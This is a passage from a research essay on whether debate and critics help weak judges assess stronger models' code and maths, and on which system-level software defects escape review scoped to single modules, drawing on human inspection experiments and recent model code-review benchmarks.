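| Maths, Qwen3.5-122B → 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Maths, gpt-oss-120B → 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Maths, Qwen3.5-35B → Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Debate helped judges significantly more than consultancy (the column with the author's defence) in five of the eight rows. This comparison favours debate in mathematics, because the defence misled the judges there. Debate clearly helped more than showing the judge only the solution in just four rows. The gpt-oss judge did no better on mathematics with a full debate than with the solution alone.

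The gains on logic and code do seem to reflect better discrimination. A reader of the post objected that the score might favour debate just because it made judges less agreeable, and Elasky and colleagues replied with other measures. Their figures imply that debate raised Youden's $J$ by 26 to 29 points over consultancy in the first three rows. However, the size of the gain on code depends on the judge's prompt. With a simpler prompt, the improvement in macro-F1 for Qwen3.5-122B and 35B fell from 14 points to 7 because consultancy did better.

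A single opening critique did about as well as the full exchange. In the three pairs that benefited in the original experiments, the judge reached the same verdict with and without the later speeches in 94% to 99% of cases. Extra computing doesn't explain the gain, at least on code, since adding a second independent consultant did not close the gap. An organisation that wants this benefit can therefore use one critique instead of a full debate.

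### What the judge does with an objection

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of summarising them.

An earlier version of *When does debate help a weak judge?* describes how a judge assessed a program with and without a critic. The task was to construct a tree with $n$ nodes whose subtree sizes add up to $s$. The program rejected an input only if $s < n$, but the smallest possible sum is $2n - 1$. Without a critic, the judge checked the sample inputs and approved the program. The critic pointed out the true minimum and suggested trying $n = 3$ and $s = 3$, where the minimum sum is 5. The judge worked through that case and rejected the program.

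In the other example, a program gave the wrong answer for $n = 0$, and the critic reported the error. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, wrote a table of checks that wrongly gave the program a special rule for zero. It then dismissed the objection with high confidence, even though it had the code and the input it needed.

In reviewed samples of its correct verdicts on code, this judge had done its own checking in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. The judges that benefited from debate on logic and code kept checking in at least 91% of cases. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that, with only five pairs in that analysis, they can't separate the two conditions from general ability.

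Even the successful judges may have added little, since their scores came within 3 points of the critic's. Qwen3.5-35B's recall, the share of relevant cases it identified, was 88% when the critic was right and 47% when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop occurs because critics make mistakes on harder problems, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge was often just following the critic. If so, an organisation could act on the critic's verdict without using the weak judge when the author's mistakes are honest.

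The critic's success shows that a separate role can help a model find its own mistakes. The strong models solved 60% to 74% of the problems, so a critic that approved every answer would be right equally often. As critics, the same models were right 76% to 91% of the time. But the proposers, critics and judges in each test all came from the same model family, so the critics and judges could miss a mistake that the whole family tends to make. After a reader raised this, Elasky and colleagues said they would try critics from other families.

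## Which system-level defects escape scoped review?

A critic can help a judge only by pointing to something the critic can see. If each reviewer sees only one module, a system-level defect, which lies in how the modules work together, may go unnoticed even if every module is reviewed perfectly.

### Why sound parts can make a faulty system

Suppose that one module of a program downloads a daily report and calls a second module to handle the connection.

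```python
# report.py
def daily_report(server, config):
    """Download the daily report. The timeout setting is in seconds."""
    timeout = config["timeout"]
    if timeout <= 0:
        raise ValueError("timeout must be positive")
    return fetch(server, "/daily", timeout)

# client.py
def fetch(server, path, timeout):
    """Request a file and give up after `timeout` milliseconds."""
    if timeout <= 0:
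        raise ValueError("timeout must be positive")
    return server.get(path, deadline=now_ms() + timeout)
```

Each module has its own reviewer, who answers two checklist questions: does the function reject invalid values, and does its documentation state the unit of time? Both reviewers correctly answer yes to both. But if a user sets the timeout to 30, meaning 30 seconds, the program gives up after 30 milliseconds. The developer may not notice, because a test server on the same computer replies in 5 milliseconds. Every download fails over a real network where replies take 200 milliseconds.

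The reviewer of `set_doses` approved a faulty function because of a false belief about Python. In this example neither reviewer believes anything false, and more skill would help them only if it led them to look outside their assignment. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 after a mistake of this kind, in which one program supplied thruster data in pound-force seconds and another treated them as newton-seconds.

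Reviewing the two modules together would expose the mismatch, but the number of combinations to review grows quickly. Twenty modules form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Most pairs may never interact, but someone has to find out which ones do. Two modules can affect each other even if neither calls the other, for example by writing to the same file.

Explicit interface contracts reduce the work of checking how modules interact. A contract specifies what a module requires from its callers and what it guarantees them. The contract for `fetch` would require a positive number of milliseconds and guarantee a file or an error within that time. The reviewer of `daily_report` could then see that passing seconds is wrong without reading the code for `fetch`. Twenty modules need 20 contracts. A program can check some of the conditions automatically, such as the unit of time if seconds and milliseconds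 have different types.

Matching interfaces are still not enough. Suppose a web page must appear within two seconds, and it requests three reports one after another, each with a limit of one second. Every call respects its contract, but the page can take three seconds. To close the gap, the contracts $C_1, \dots, C_n$ must jointly imply the property $P$ that the system needs:

$$C_1 \land C_2 \land \dots \land C_n \Rightarrow P.$$

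If this holds and every module satisfies its contract, then separate reviews of the modules do establish $P$. Somebody has to check the implication, which requires understanding the whole system, but the contracts are usually much shorter than the code.

### Kinds of defect that escape

The table sorts the defects that scoped review tends to miss into six classes, with an invented example of each.

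| Class | Example | Why each part looks sound |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatched interface | One module sends seconds and another expects milliseconds. | Each module agrees with its own documentation. |
| Delocalised defect | A call passes the end date of a booking before the start date. | The correct order appears only in another file. |
| Unassigned omission | No module deletes the temporary files. | Each reviewer supposes that another module does it. |
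| Wrong shared assumption | Every module assumes that a customer has one address. | The modules agree with each other and with the specification. |
| Timing or resource interaction | Ten modules can each open 20 database connections, but the database allows 100. | No module exceeds its own limit. |
| Breakage of earlier work | A function starts returning nothing instead of an empty list, and an old caller crashes. | The old caller is not part of the change. |

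The classes overlap, since a mismatch in units is also delocalised if the two units appear in different files, but they differ in what would expose them. Contracts between modules would catch the mismatch in units but not the wrong assumption about addresses, because the contracts would contain the same assumption. Unassigned omissions are a particular risk when assignments are narrow. Porter and Votta's scenarios, for example, addressed only about half of the faults that their checklist did. Breakage of earlier work matters most when agents make many changes in a row, as in Cuadron and Gupta's chains of requests.

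Older fault studies suggest that such defects are common. In the mid-1980s Dewayne Perry and Michael Evangelist classed about two thirds of the faults in a sample from a large real-time system as interface faults. Their broad definition included timing problems and badly coordinated changes. In 1993 Robyn Lutz analysed 387 software errors from the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. The safety-related ones arose most often from requirements documents that didn't match what the system needed, and from misunderstandings about how the software interacted with the rest of the spacecraft. Engineers found these errors during integration and system testing, after testing the parts, so the sample leans towards system-level defects.

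Coding agents make similar mistakes. *CrossSWE* (2026) sets tasks that require coordinated changes to several code repositories. Inconsistencies between repositories were the most common cause of failure for all five models tested, accounting for 44% of one GPT model's failures, 41% of Claude's and 29% of DeepSeek's. These shares would be lower in ordinary work, because the tasks were built to need such coordination. *LoLBench* (2026) tested 28 agents on long projects in large systems. Their most common failure was to change some of the necessary files and modules but miss others. These omissions are almost invisible to a reviewer who sees only the changed lines, because the mistake is in a file the agent never touched.

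*AACR-Bench* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that about half of ordinary review comments depend on more than the changed lines. It collected 1,505 comments on 200 pull requests, and experienced engineers judged what a reviewer would have to see to make each one. The changed lines were enough for 754 comments (50%), 518 (34%) required the rest of the file, and 233 (15%) required other files or the description of the change. Models had first suggested about three quarters of the comments, so the 15% is too low if models are worse at noticing problems that span files.

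### Three experiments on object-oriented code

The best human evidence on delocalised defects comes from Alastair Dunsmore, Marc Roper and Murray Wood at the University of Strathclyde. They studied object-oriented code, in which each class combines data with the functions, called methods, that work on it. One operation often passes through several short methods in different classes, so a reader who sees one class may see only part of the operation. In each of their three experiments, third-year students reviewed about 200 lines of Java that extended a system the students had programmed.

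The first experiment, reported in Dunsmore's *Investigating Effective Inspection of Object-Oriented Code* (2002), examined what made defects hard to find. In it, 41 students read code ad hoc for up to two hours. Each student got one of two versions, each with ten defects, and found between six and seven on average. To fully understand nine of the 20 defects, students needed information from outside the 200 lines being inspected. On average, they found these nine 51% of the time and the other eleven 76% of the time. Nobody noticed that a loop deleted items from the list it was going through, which was a problem only because of how Java's library handles lists. Dunsmore, Roper and Wood (2000), in *Object-oriented inspection in the face of delocalisation*, concluded that inspection needs a way to bring distant information to the reader.

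Twenty defects is a small sample, and some appeared in both versions. Two of the nine non-local defects were exceptions, ranking among the easiest to find with detection rates of 100% and 91%. Both contradicted the class diagram the students had, as well as what they knew about libraries. Distance seems to matter much less when a document gives the reader the missing information, as a contract is meant to do.

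For the second experiment, Dunsmore devised a technique called abstraction-driven reading. The reader starts with the methods that depend least on other code and writes a short description of what each one does, following references to other classes until they understand them. In one example, a method should report whether an email address belongs to a registered user, but the faulty code returns false either way. A reader who describes the code accurately will therefore find the defect.

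Fifty-three students first read one extension to a hotel booking system ad hoc and two weeks later read another with the new abstraction technique. They found slightly more defects with the technique, on average 3.9 instead of 3.4 of the 13 in one extension and 3.4 instead of 3.0 of the 10 in the other, but neither difference was close to statistically significant. The ad hoc readers all missed the same three defects, all delocalised, while between 12% and 32% of the abstraction readers found each one. But 75% of ad hoc readers noticed a call that passed its arguments in the wrong order, compared with 32% of abstraction readers. Noticing it required looking back at a method in another class, and the abstraction readers mostly worked forwards in the prescribed order.

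The third experiment compared three techniques on an extension to an airline booking system with 14 defects, eight of them delocalised. Sixty-nine students formed three equal groups. The first used a checklist of 18 questions that Dunsmore had derived from 46 defects in the earlier experiments. The second used abstraction-driven reading. The third started from a use case, for example cancelling a booking, and made up scenarios for it, such as the cancellation succeeding, no such booking existing, or the flight leaving today. This group predicted the result of each scenario and used a diagram to trace the calls between classes.

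| Average per student | Checklist | Abstraction | Use case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects found, of 14 | 7.3 | 6.2 | 5.7 |
| Share of delocalised defects found | 45% | 46% | 38% |
| Share of local defects found | 62% | 42% | 46% |
| False alarms | 3.4 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Minutes taken | 72 | 77 | 82 |

The difference in the total number of defects is significant only at the 10% level. *Practical Code Inspection Techniques for Object-Oriented Systems* (Dunsmore, Roper and Wood, 2003) reports that the checklist was the most effective technique overall but that abstraction-driven reading seemed to deal better with delocalisation. The second and third rows of the table, calculated from the detection rates in Dunsmore's thesis, give little support to the claim about delocalisation. Abstraction readers found about as many delocalised defects as checklist readers and far fewer local ones, so they were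 better at delocalised defects only relative to their own performance on local ones.

Dunsmore recommends teams that combine at least two techniques. By the same detection rates, an average pair of checklist readers would have found 9.9 of the 14 defects, and a checklist reader paired with an abstraction reader would have found 9.4. Both kinds of pair would have found 4.9 of the eight delocalised defects, so replacing one checklist reader with an abstraction reader would have gained nothing on the defects for which Dunsmore designed the abstraction technique.

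The checklist had an advantage because 11 of the 14 defects resembled those it was based on. A company with good records of its own defects could build a checklist with the same advantage, but not for a new kind of system. Omissions were hard to find with every technique. No abstraction reader noticed a missing method call, because a description of what the code does leaves out any step the code lacks. The omission was found by 30% of use-case readers, whose diagram showed the call, and 26% of checklist readers, whose checklist had them compare each method with its specification.

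The experiments also give some evidence about weak reviewers. In the second experiment, eight of the nine weakest ad hoc readers improved with abstraction-driven reading, while four of the twelve strongest got notably worse. This isn't strong evidence, because people selected for extreme scores usually score closer to the average next time, whatever technique they use. The third experiment avoids this problem by ranking students by their earlier programming marks. Better students found more defects with the checklist and with use cases, but slightly fewer with abstraction-driven reading. Each of these comparisons includes at most 20 students, and Dunsmore reports no significance test for them.

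### Splitting a change before review

Scoped review often begins by dividing a large change into smaller ones. Di Biase and colleagues (2018), in *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, tested whether this helps. They recruited 28 professional developers and graduate students to review about 100 changed lines in seven files of a small arcade game. The changes added a new enemy behavior and moved a method shared by several enemies into their parent class. Half of the reviewers got both changes in one pull request, and the other half got them in two.

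The researchers had planted three defects. Reviewers of the combined change found 20 of a possible 42 and reviewers of the separate changes found 17, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.6). Those reviewing the combined change raised six false alarms, and those reviewing the separate changes raised one (p = 0.03). Review times were similar.

So splitting the change made the reviews more precise without a clear loss of detection, although an experiment with 14 people in each group could have missed a moderate loss. The result for false alarms is also fragile, because it rests on only seven comments and the researchers did not correct for testing several outcomes. In one false alarm, a reviewer of the combined change misjudged the wider system, claiming that only one class used a method when others did too. Screen recordings suggested that reviewers of the combined change explored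 the surrounding code less.

The two changes had separate purposes, and reviewers of both versions could browse the whole project. The experiment therefore supports separating unrelated changes, but it doesn't show that a team can safely divide one change into interdependent parts or hide the rest of the code from each reviewer.

### Models with access to the whole repository

A company can give a model far more code than a person could read in two hours, which OpenAI found useful when it developed a reviewer for its own software. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) compares GPT-5 given only the changed lines with GPT-5 given the whole repository and the ability to run code. Human evaluators judged the comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. With the wider access, the model caught more critical issues and raised fewer false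 alarms, which suggests it was better at telling real issues from false ones. But the comparison added repository access and code execution together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. The result also comes from OpenAI, which sells the reviewer.

In a talk with the same title, Trębacz points out that even a reviewer with the full repository doesn't know what the developer intended and often can't see the environment where the code will run. Many wrong shared assumptions would therefore go undetected.

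Other researchers found that more context did not help, or even did harm. Kumar (2026) tested eight models on 100 pull requests in *SWE-PRBench*, using three kinds of prompt. The first contained the change and a summary, the second added extracts from related code, and the third added outlines of the tests. All eight models scored highest with the first prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 0.19 to 0.14 and 0.12 on a combined score that rewards matching human reviewers' comments and penalises invented problems. The sharpest drop was on issues that depend on surrounding code in the same file, where the extracts should have helped most. Kumar suggests that models have trouble focusing on the changed lines.

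However, Kumar's prompts contained only 2,000 to 2,500 tokens (short pieces of text), so even the fullest one held a tiny part of a repository. A program also chose which extracts the models saw. A reviewer that can search may do better because it can look up the definition of `fetch` when it reaches the call and ignore everything else.

Zhang and colleagues' results fit this explanation only partly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 43% of the verified comments without extra context. Adding three automatically retrieved extracts left this share unchanged with one search method and lowered it to 36% with another. When the same model worked as an agent that could explore the repository, it became much more selective. The share of its comments that were valid rose from 9% to 40%, but it made only 10% of the verified comments. When GPT-5.2 worked as an agent, its share of the verified comments fell from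 47% to 3%, while the valid share of its own comments rose only from 7% to 10%. Access to the repository evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will use it well.

The largest of the recent tests, *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), traced bugs that people had confirmed and fixed back to the pull requests that introduced them. It used 1,000 review tasks from open-source projects and 800 from a company's private code. Each agent could explore the repository and run code, and got credit if the bug was among its top five comments. On the open-source tasks, the best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, caught 72% of the bugs. It caught 80% of those that human reviewers had found before the change was merged and 64% of those that people found only later.

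The agents had more difficulty with bugs that required non-local reasoning and with bugs in larger, more varied changes. Their performance fell by up to 25.5% on the private code, partly because more of its bugs required knowledge of the project. The agents spent most of their turns reading and searching code and rarely ran it. Some trusted a misleading comment or description, and others failed to consider how the rest of the repository behaved. Every task contained a bug, so the test could not measure how often the agents would reject correct code.

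The agents tested in *CR-Bench* (2026) were good at finding interface and integration problems, but often missed defects that depended on code or an environment outside the change. If both sides of an interface mismatch appear in the changed lines, the reviewer only has to compare them. The location of the evidence may therefore be a better predictor of a miss than the type of defect. In the follow-up, *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), the best systems caught only about a third of known defects, but two of the three setups tested could not run code or use tools.

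A case at Anthropic shows that wider access may still not be enough for a weaker model. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, describes a change meant to make the company's coding agent discard its old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the agent kept discarding reasoning at every later step and became forgetful. The defect involved three systems: the agent's context management, the interface through which it calls the model, and the model's extended reasoning. The change passed several human and automated reviews.

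Anthropic later gave two models the faulty change and the repositories needed to understand it. Opus 4.7 found the bug and the older Opus 4.6 did not. This is a single case, and Anthropic doesn't report whether Opus 4.7 would have found the bug without the extra repositories. But it fits Yang and colleagues' results, in which the detection rate rose from 48% with Opus 4.6 to 72% with Opus 5. Prompts that encouraged agents to explore raised performance by at most 5.8%.

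### What might catch these defects

Usage-based reading, in which the reviewer ranks use cases by importance and traces them through the system, should help because a trace crosses the boundaries between modules. Someone tracing "download the daily report" would follow the number 30 from `daily_report` into `fetch` and could notice that its unit changes. Thomas Thelin, Per Runeson and Claes Wohlin developed the technique and compared it with a checklist in an experiment published in 2003. Reviewers who used it were better at finding the faults that mattered most to users. That is a good reason to use it, but those faults are not necessarily system-level defects. McMeekin and colleagues later found no significant difference between this technique and a checklist on Java code. In Dunsmore's study, reviewers using a similar use-case technique did worst of the three groups on delocalised defects,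 and several complained that the use cases left some of the code unread.

Another option is to make one reviewer responsible for integration. Parnas and Weiss similarly asked a few people for overall reviews, but there seems to be no controlled experiment on such a role. The closest evidence from models is that prompts encouraging exploration produced a modest gain and raised costs by only 10%. Using several agents improved performance by 4.7% at more than five times the cost.

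An integration reviewer with no further instructions also has the hardest job on the team, which makes it a poor job for a weak model. A weak reviewer might do better if asked to list, for every call between modules, the unit, type and permitted range of each value the caller sends and of each value the other module expects. Even a weak model could probably fill in "seconds" and "milliseconds" for the daily report. The list would not expose a wrong shared assumption, or a page that is too slow because three delays, each permitted, add up. Nobody seems to have measured how many mismatches this method would catch.

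End-to-end tests run the whole system as a user would, so they can catch a faulty interaction between modules that nobody thought to check. In the timeout example, one test against a server with realistic delays would reveal the defect. If the tests for older features stay in use, they can also catch changes that break those features. But an end-to-end test covers only the situations it creates. A system with 20 settings that can each be on or off has about a million configurations. Eight well-chosen tests can cover every combination of values for every pair of settings, but they can miss a failure that requires particular values of three settings.

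Some failures also depend on the order of events. Anthropic's bug went undetected in unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by the company's own staff because it appeared only after a session had been idle for more than an hour. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce, and the company took over a week to find the cause. A test that simulated a pause of more than an hour and then checked the agent's memory over several further steps could have caught the bug, but someone would first have had to think of that sequence.
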